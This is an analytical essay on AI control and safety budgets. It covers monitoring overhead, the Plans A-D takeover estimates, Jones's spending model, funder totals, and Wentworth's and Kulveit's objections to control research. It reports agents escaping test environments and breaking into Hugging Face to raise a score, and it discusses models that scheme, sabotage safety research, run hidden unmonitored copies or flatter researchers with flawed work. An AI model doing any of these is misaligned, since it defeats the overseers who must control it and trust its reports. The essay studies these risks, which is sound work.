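Shlegeris doubts that governments will cap risk effectively. Redwood Research expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than choose between a 10% and a 20% limit. If a company shows that it has met a legal limit, Shlegeris expects to think that the assessment is wrong, not that the limit is too high.

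An advocate in this position should compare how much each measure reduces risk with how much influence it takes to get it adopted. Suppose a month of campaigning would get a company to adopt a measure that cuts risk by 1 point, while one that cuts it by 3 points would take ten months. The smaller measure is the better use of the first month, even if the larger one is less of a burden on the company. How well the public understands a measure, who is likely to support it and how easily it can be verified may all matter more than the burden on the company. Shlegeris also favours measures that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. This is one reason to choose control, which outsiders can test more reliably than alignment.

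### Ten concerned employees

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a case where an AI company has very little will to act. Ten people there are seriously worried about models with bad aims. The company talks about AI risk now and then but doesn't take this risk seriously. As at many start-ups, staff can try things without much permission, so the ten can set up safety measures as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their measures have to be cheap and very easy for other staff to comply with.

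The standard of safety is far below what a cautious developer would want. Such a developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes during the first year of use, and less than 5% if the AI tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably stop developers from holding themselves to these limits.

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten researchers having 3% of the company's compute. If compute were divided equally among 1,000 researchers, the ten would get 1%. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind guessed they would get 0.3%, because the company would expect more benefit from other uses. He thought even this was enough for useful safety work.

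The table shows how much of the agents' work the team could monitor at each level if that work uses 30% of the company's compute and the team spends its whole allowance on monitoring. The overheads are OpenAI's 20%, the 2% from the earlier two-stage example and the 1% that Anthropic reported for its classifiers.

| Team's share of compute | Work covered at 20% overhead | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
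| 3% | 50% | All | All |
| 1% | 17% | All | All |
| 0.3% | 5% | 50% | All |

For a team this small, cutting the compute each check uses to a tenth does as much as getting ten times the compute, and is probably easier. Staff time may then be the tighter limit. If the ten team members spend a fifth of their working hours on alarms, they have 4,000 hours a year, enough to review 8,000 alarms at half an hour each. With ten million sessions a year, they could review fewer than one session in a thousand.

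Measures are most likely to survive if the team can run them without delaying anyone else. For example, it can check transcripts after the work is finished, keep good records and collect evidence that models misbehave. These measures can be complicated as long as the team handles the extra work itself. A check is more likely to last if it also catches other problems the company cares about, such as users getting around a product's rules. Tighter access, human approval before an agent acts, and pauses in training all make other people's work harder, so a team with no power to delay anything would soon lose them.

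That leaves the team better at finding misconduct than at preventing it. Somebody with authority still has to act on an alarm, and at OpenAI the staff who saw the warning in June let the hacking test continue.

Shah doubted that any useful measure would leave other people's work unaffected, since even gathering information means bothering colleagues. Checking agents' work afterwards seemed manageable to him, especially alongside analysis that the company wanted. Other commenters worried that the company would keep its teams apart, avoid hiring people with safety concerns, or move its most advanced work to a small trusted group. Shah also thought that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve little.

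Outsiders can help by developing measures that the team can adopt with few resources. If the careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible competitors should perhaps prioritize this work over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, because staff elsewhere can do research that benefits everyone.

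Shlegeris has since become less keen on this plan and now puts more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Redwood Research still considers it reasonably likely that an important source of safety will be measures that take few resources and are carried out by a few insiders. Thinking from a company's point of view made Redwood's researchers more practical, but Shlegeris worries that it also made them focus too much on what people with little influence can do. The curve above supports both plans. The first 1% of slowdown cuts the risk from 20% to 16.7%, more than any later 1% does. But getting the risk down to 5% takes a 15% slowdown, which ten people with little influence could not impose.

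### How the plan changes with time and will

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, described a range of such situations in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters. Hamamoto reports the following estimates by Eli Lifland, another co-author of the scenario. The time given is how long it takes to get from AI that automates programming to AI that could take over.

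| Plan | Who acts | Time | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and verify it | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C | The leading developer spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | Developers race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |

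Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, and the co-authors disagree widely. For Plan D, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10% to Greenblatt's 55%. All five who gave estimates think Plan D is the most likely to happen.

In Plan D, safety work gets about 200 researcher-years and the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year. In Plan A, it gets a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years, which is 40 times as much compute per researcher-year. So with more time and will, methods that replace researchers' time with compute become more valuable.

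In Plan C, the leading developer can slow down for a few months and has to decide when. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who led *AI 2040*, would by default save most of the slowdown until AI models are capable enough to take over safety research. If AI makes that research three times as fast, a six-month slowdown produces 18 months' worth of it. But the developer must keep increasingly capable models under control until they can take over the research. If control measures might fail before then, the developer has more reason to slow down earlier, although Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control to have more time later. In Plan D, nobody can delay the next model, so the safety team may have to wait for stronger models and do what research it can with them while developers keep racing.

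These estimates also allow a rough comparison between better techniques and more will. On Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 points. A campaign with a 10% chance of causing that move therefore adds 1.5 points on average, as much as a technique certain to raise Plan D's chance from 25% to 26.5%. According to a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt doesn't expect Plan A to happen but still thinks it is worth pushing for something like it, because even a partial or badly executed version would help.

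### How much to spend on each action

Whatever its safety budget, a company has to spread it over everything its agents do. Shlegeris argues in an earlier post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that researchers often neglect this. He thinks the more important case, at least for early powerful models, is an AI that takes far too many actions for people to examine them all, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Researchers tend to imagine an AI so clever that people can't understand its actions at all.

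Suppose agents make 1,000,000 changes to a company's code in a year, 100 of them harmful. Reviewers would notice 60 of the harmful changes if they spent $1 on each change, 85 if they spent $20, 95 if they spent $500 and all 100 if they spent $20,000.

| Spent on each change | Total cost | Harmful changes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 million | 60 |
| $20 | $20 million | 85 |
| $500 | $500 million | 95 |
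| $20,000 | $20 billion | 100 |

Humans could understand all of the harmful changes, but a company that spends $20 reviewing each change will miss 15 of the harmful ones. If a new technique made every review ten times cheaper, the same $20 million would buy what used to be $200 worth of review per change. That still isn't enough to find the changes that used to take $500, so even after a large improvement, the company may catch no more harmful changes unless it also spends more.

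The company could instead spend $500 on each of the most suspicious 4% of changes, which also costs $20 million, not counting the cost of picking them out. This finds more harmful changes than spending $20 on every change if that 4% contains at least 90 of the 100 harmful changes and those are no harder to spot than the other harmful ones. Otherwise, spreading the budget evenly is better.

A developer faces the same question when it trains models on reviewers' judgments. If more capable models need fewer examples, as Mallen and Belrose's tests suggested, the developer can spend more on each example.

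Waiting for reviews also slows the agent down. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, 2% of them need review, and it has to wait ten minutes for each review. An hour's work then takes 80 minutes. Hiring more reviewers lets the company review more actions at once, but it doesn't shorten each ten-minute wait. The delay makes the agent less useful, and the ten employees could not expect colleagues to put up with it.

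### Could better hacking undo cheap measures?

A reader of Shlegeris's newer post wanted cheap control measures that any company could adopt, but worried that future models would remove much of their benefit. The reader argued that AI models are getting better at hacking, and that many monitors and other control measures are software that a model could attack. Companies also run models without their usual refusals and give them targets to hack, sometimes with less monitoring.

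The escapes from OpenAI's test and training environments in July and September make this hard to dismiss.

A cheap measure doesn't have to last long to be worth having. If it costs $1 million to set up and averts $5 million of expected losses a year, it pays for itself in about ten weeks, so it is worthwhile even if a new model defeats it after six months. The developer does have to retest it with each new model and include those tests in its cost.

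Some cheap measures, such as the standing instructions that OpenAI added when it repeated its hacking test, also work by making an attack less likely rather than by withstanding one. But a model hiding bad aims might ignore such instructions. Ordinary computer security is a better defence against that kind of model. It also keeps out human attackers, so a company has reasons to pay for it even if it doubts that its models would ever scheme.

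These answers work less well as models improve. If better hacking halved what each measure achieves for a given slowdown, the developer in the example would have to slow down by 10% instead of 5% to keep its risk at 10%. If models could defeat every measure that slows the developer by less than 5%, ten employees allowed to slow it by only 1% would achieve nothing. Only a developer willing to give up much more, perhaps by not using the model at all, could then reduce the risk. This strengthens the case for Shlegeris's shift towards asking companies for bigger sacrifices.

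## How much to spend on AI risk, and how much of it on control

In Shlegeris's safety-usefulness model, the safety budget depends on what a developer will give up. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes an economist's approach, starting from what people would pay to be safer, and applies it to the chance that AI kills everyone.

### Pricing a small risk of death

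US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and base it on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death, about one will die, so removing the risk is worth $10 million to the group, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the US, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

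Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People cut back on economic activity, and the US lost nearly 4% of GDP, about $3,400 a person. At $10 million per life, the loss was worthwhile if the cutbacks lowered the average person's risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. But it shows that a country will accept a loss of this size when the danger is obvious.

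### Jones's model

The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk satisfies

share spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption in 2023. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness, which means 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

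The full model adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

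| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, the best amount was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

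### Ten years of spending at one year's price

The recommended shares are too high for the risks in the table, because the model includes ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year when calculating the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. Removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, and this spending removes only a third of it, worth about $33,000.

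Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. So the right share is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, with Jones's other assumptions, the first dollar averts only about 40 cents of losses, and it is best to spend nothing.

The simple version needs the same correction but still favours spending something, because it assumes that the first dollars do far more than later ones. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and $10 million gives $1,000 a person, or 1.8% of one year's consumption. Over ten years, that is $100 a person each year, or $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans.

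Jones's headline figures may still be about right, because the risk may be well above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those estimates are guesses, and they cover more than the next ten years.

### How much risk a dollar removes

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion programme therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline case, $1 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 8 million. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 10,000, the programme would be worth 340 times its cost. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer, because nobody can observe whether past spending prevented an extinction.

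Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI developer under a regulator and finds much larger effects. Moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also takes compute from research on more capable AI models lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

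In Gan's model, using part of one developer's compute removes a third or more of the risk, while in Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter. Each result depends on its author's assumptions about safety research and is not a measurement. The gap between the two results matters more for deciding how much to spend than any dispute about the value of a life.

The next billion dollars may also achieve less than the last if there are too few people to spend it well. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety, describes its staff time as the main limit on its impact.

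### What funders and companies spend

The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion in AI safety grants for 2026, more than three times the 2025 total.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
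| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The total is rough because funders give to each other, so some money is counted twice, and because the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. The foundation had not published a list of these grants by November 1. Coefficient Giving's figure, the largest, is more reliable because the organization reported in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion and had committed $352 million in August alone.

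Companies also pay for safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute. Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Other developers' shares may be very different. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

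Suppose AI companies together use $100 billion of research compute a year and 6% of it goes to safety. Adding that $6 billion to the grants would bring the total to nearly $8 billion. That is less than a quarter of the $34 billion from the simple version of Jones's model, which counts only American lives and assumes a risk of only 1%.

The industry has plenty of money to close the gap. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* puts capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, although some of that was not for AI. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A 5% levy on the four companies' capital spending would have raised about $25 billion in those nine months.

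In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose moving compute instead of money. Companies would disclose their compute use to an auditor and shift some compute from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to agree on something stronger.

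### What control gets

Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the group most closely associated with AI control. That is about $35 million a year, or 2% of the 2026 grants. Redwood doesn't work only on control, and other groups work on it too, so 2% is only a rough guide to control's share. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

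Developers' monitoring may cost far more than all the research on control. At OpenAI's 20% overhead, monitoring $1 billion of compute costs $200 million, nearly six times Redwood's yearly grant. Monitoring can pay for itself by preventing incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Research on control is harder to justify this way, because most of its value depends on how much it helps with later, more dangerous models.

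### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that control deals with only a small part of the danger. He expects AI models of roughly human ability that can do useful research to come first. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, comes later, and this is what he expects to kill people if nobody has solved alignment by then.

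Supporters of control hope to use early models they don't trust to work out how to align later ones. Wentworth replies that the early models' main failure will probably be "slop", work that looks good but is wrong. In his scenario, researchers ask an AI how to align superintelligence and find nothing wrong with its answer, but they can't test it without building the dangerous system. So the company goes ahead with a method that doesn't work.

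The AI in this story isn't scheming, so even a perfect check for scheming would not prevent the failure. Wentworth describes several variations. The AI might flatter the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The researchers might ask it to criticise its own proposal and get subtly flawed reassurances, because an argument that convinces them is easier to find than a real solution. Or the company might have a good solution but use only a simplified version of it.

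Many researchers put the chance that an early model schemes and succeeds at 2% to 20%. Wentworth finds this range sensible but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. He also doubts that today's control methods will work on much stronger AI. If a model's written reasoning grew as long as the records of a whole society, nobody could read more than a tiny part of it. Spot checks would help little, because each passage would make sense only in context.

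One reader put numbers on the argument in a comment on the essay. The reader assumed that the first stage carries a 10% risk and the second a 99% risk, and that spending $1 billion on either stage roughly doubles the odds of surviving it. Spending the money on control would then lower the first risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment would lower the second to 98%. The table adds two cases in which the second stage is less dangerous.

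| Risk in the second stage | Chance of surviving both stages | With $1 billion for control | With $1 billion for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

If the second stage carries a 99% risk, alignment does 18 times as much good per dollar as control. They do equal good per dollar only when the two stages are equally dangerous. Wentworth's ranking therefore holds for anyone who shares his view of superintelligence, as long as money goes equally far in both fields.

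That last assumption is doubtful. Redwood Research thinks developers can control early models without any fundamental breakthrough, while Wentworth himself says humanity has no idea how to align a superintelligence. If $1 billion for alignment lowered the second risk by only 0.05 percentage points instead of 1, control would be a slightly better use of the money even in the first row.

The reader who made up the numbers concluded that both fields deserve billions. In the first row, control adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth $1.7 trillion at $10 million per American life. Wentworth's objection is stronger when skilled researchers are the scarce resource, because a researcher working on control is then not working on alignment.

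### The defence of control

Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's essay describes control's limits fairly but doesn't show that control should get less than about 20% of safety research. A fifth of the 2026 grants would be $370 million, more than ten times Redwood's yearly grant, although much of the 2026 total goes to policy and training rather than research.

His main argument is that an early model that escapes or sabotages research would make everything afterwards harder. For example, developers might rush to build a superintelligence they can't control to deal with the escaped model. Control also gives other safety research more time, even if it never works on superintelligence. Shlegeris thinks control would probably reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent models too.

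Redwood Research also wants to get useful work out of scheming models. Such a model might do its worst work on safety, where bad results are hard to recognise, and do better work on making AI more capable, where tests expose poor work quickly. If so, control would help safety research more than it helps capabilities research. Another commenter doubted this because a scheming model might also sabotage capabilities research to avoid being replaced by a stronger model.

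Some readers objected that unless governments also agree to a pause, control will speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on safety. Shlegeris answered that this applies to almost any safety plan without a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Another defender of control proposed a less ambitious goal than aligning a superintelligence: humans would use controlled models to develop trustworthy models that are just capable enough to take over safety research.

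The practical case for control is stronger than any of these forecasts. Outsiders can test control more easily than alignment, by trying to get harmful actions past it. It can also take little compute, as with Anthropic's classifiers, which use about 1%. But neither advantage answers Wentworth's objection, because a measure can have both and still miss most of the danger.

Eight months after Shlegeris's reply, Wentworth wrote that the two of them had found their real disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth thinks early models are unlikely to scheme or that their scheming would be fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite.

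### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit (2025) goes further in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* and suggests that control could do harm. Control makes little difference if alignment is going well, but if alignment is failing, it may stop the medium-sized accidents that would have frightened people into acting. Kulveit argues that the world already has many defences against a takeover, so an AI that got out early would probably fail in public. If the company stops it first, people may hear only that the safety systems worked as designed.

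Kulveit says it took deaths to make governments act on aviation problems that people in the industry already knew about. Kulveit also compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the worst ones. People feel safe and build close to the river, so the worst flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Suppose an early accident would lead to reforms that halve a later 20% risk of catastrophe. Without control, the chance of such an accident is 50%, so the overall risk is 15%. Control lowers the chance of an accident to 10%, which raises the overall risk to 19%. To bring the overall risk below 15%, control would also have to cut the later risk directly by more than a fifth.

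The result changes if the company reports what it catches. Suppose the company publishes convincing evidence of each attempt, so that half of the accidents prevented by control still lead to the reforms. The chance of reform then rises from 10% to 30%, and the overall risk falls to 17%. Control now has to cut the later risk directly by only about an eighth.

A long reply to Kulveit argued that the most dangerous misconduct would give the public no warning anyway. A capable AI might secretly run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company or sabotage safety research, and nobody would find out without looking. The reply also argued that an AI would be unlikely to kill many people until it had a good chance of winning, and by then a warning would come too late.

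Kulveit answered that hiding is harder than it sounds, because even quite clever AI may make mistakes, and that it is better for those mistakes to happen in public while the systems are still weak. Kulveit also doubted that any company would shut down after catching its own model sabotaging its work.

### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Kulveit's argument fairly well. Earlier warnings inside OpenAI did not end the hacking tests, and the company paused training and extended its monitoring only after the break-in. Governments have also acted, though it is hard to know how much this incident influenced them. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October a US government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and ordered a system for reporting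 incidents.

Some evidence also supports Kulveit's expectation that companies will play down the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic had itself disclosed in August that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

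The same events count against Kulveit in another way. After the incident, OpenAI first added more control, so the public accident and the monitoring were complements. Nobody died, which suggests that an accident can serve as a warning without being a disaster. The public learned how the agents had worked together because OpenAI had kept their transcripts and let outsiders read them, much as control researchers recommend. People might have learned very little from an accident at a company with poor records.

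Some of the evidence also supports Wentworth. The agents in the year's best-known incident were trying to get a high score, which is not the kind of failure that control research focuses on. METR's AI analysts fit his argument more closely, because their reports were misleading even though METR noticed no deliberate lies. If AI models make such mistakes when they describe past events, they may well make worse ones when they propose ways to align a superintelligence.

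But monitoring also stops harmful actions by a model that isn't scheming. An agent that breaks into another company to improve its score does the same damage as one with a hidden plan, and a validator that reads its transcript can catch either. So the incidents strengthen the case for running monitors now. They are much less relevant to whether another $35 million a year should go to control research, because nobody has yet caught an early model in the kind of patient scheme that this research is meant to defeat.

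### Facts and values

Most of these disagreements are about facts. Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about how often early models will scheme, how hard that would be to fix and how much of the danger comes later. Kulveit and the defenders of control disagree about whether a dangerous AI would give itself away and whether companies would act on an attempt they had stopped.

Developers could gather evidence on some of this fairly cheaply. A company could test how well researchers spot slop by planting 100 known errors in AI-written safety research and counting how many its reviewers catch. At $500 of a reviewer's time for each error, the test would cost $50,000. A low catch rate would support moving money from checks for scheming to checks for honest mistakes. Companies could test Kulveit's claim about them by publishing the serious attempts they stop and what they change afterwards.

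Giving future people more weight nearly doubled the best share of GDP to spend in Jones's model, and how much weight they should get is a question of values. People who disagree about that can still agree to spend more. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. But when all the costs are counted, that conclusion depends heavily on whether the risk from AI is closer to 1% or 10%, which is a question of fact.

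Kulveit's objection raises a moral question as well as a factual one. One commenter thought it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen in the hope of preventing a larger one. Kulveit replied that the essay is not a proposal to cause such catastrophes on purpose as warnings. But a funder who accepted the argument and withheld money from control would still be risking the lives of people who had no say in the decision.

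Another commenter on Wentworth's essay said that extracting work from vast numbers of AI models under constant surveillance could be a moral horror. A defender of control answered that the methods mostly frustrate a model's wish to take over, and that developers should try to learn what models want and satisfy it where they can, for instance by preserving models so that they can be compensated later. If control can harm AI models in this way, none of these budgets account for that harm.
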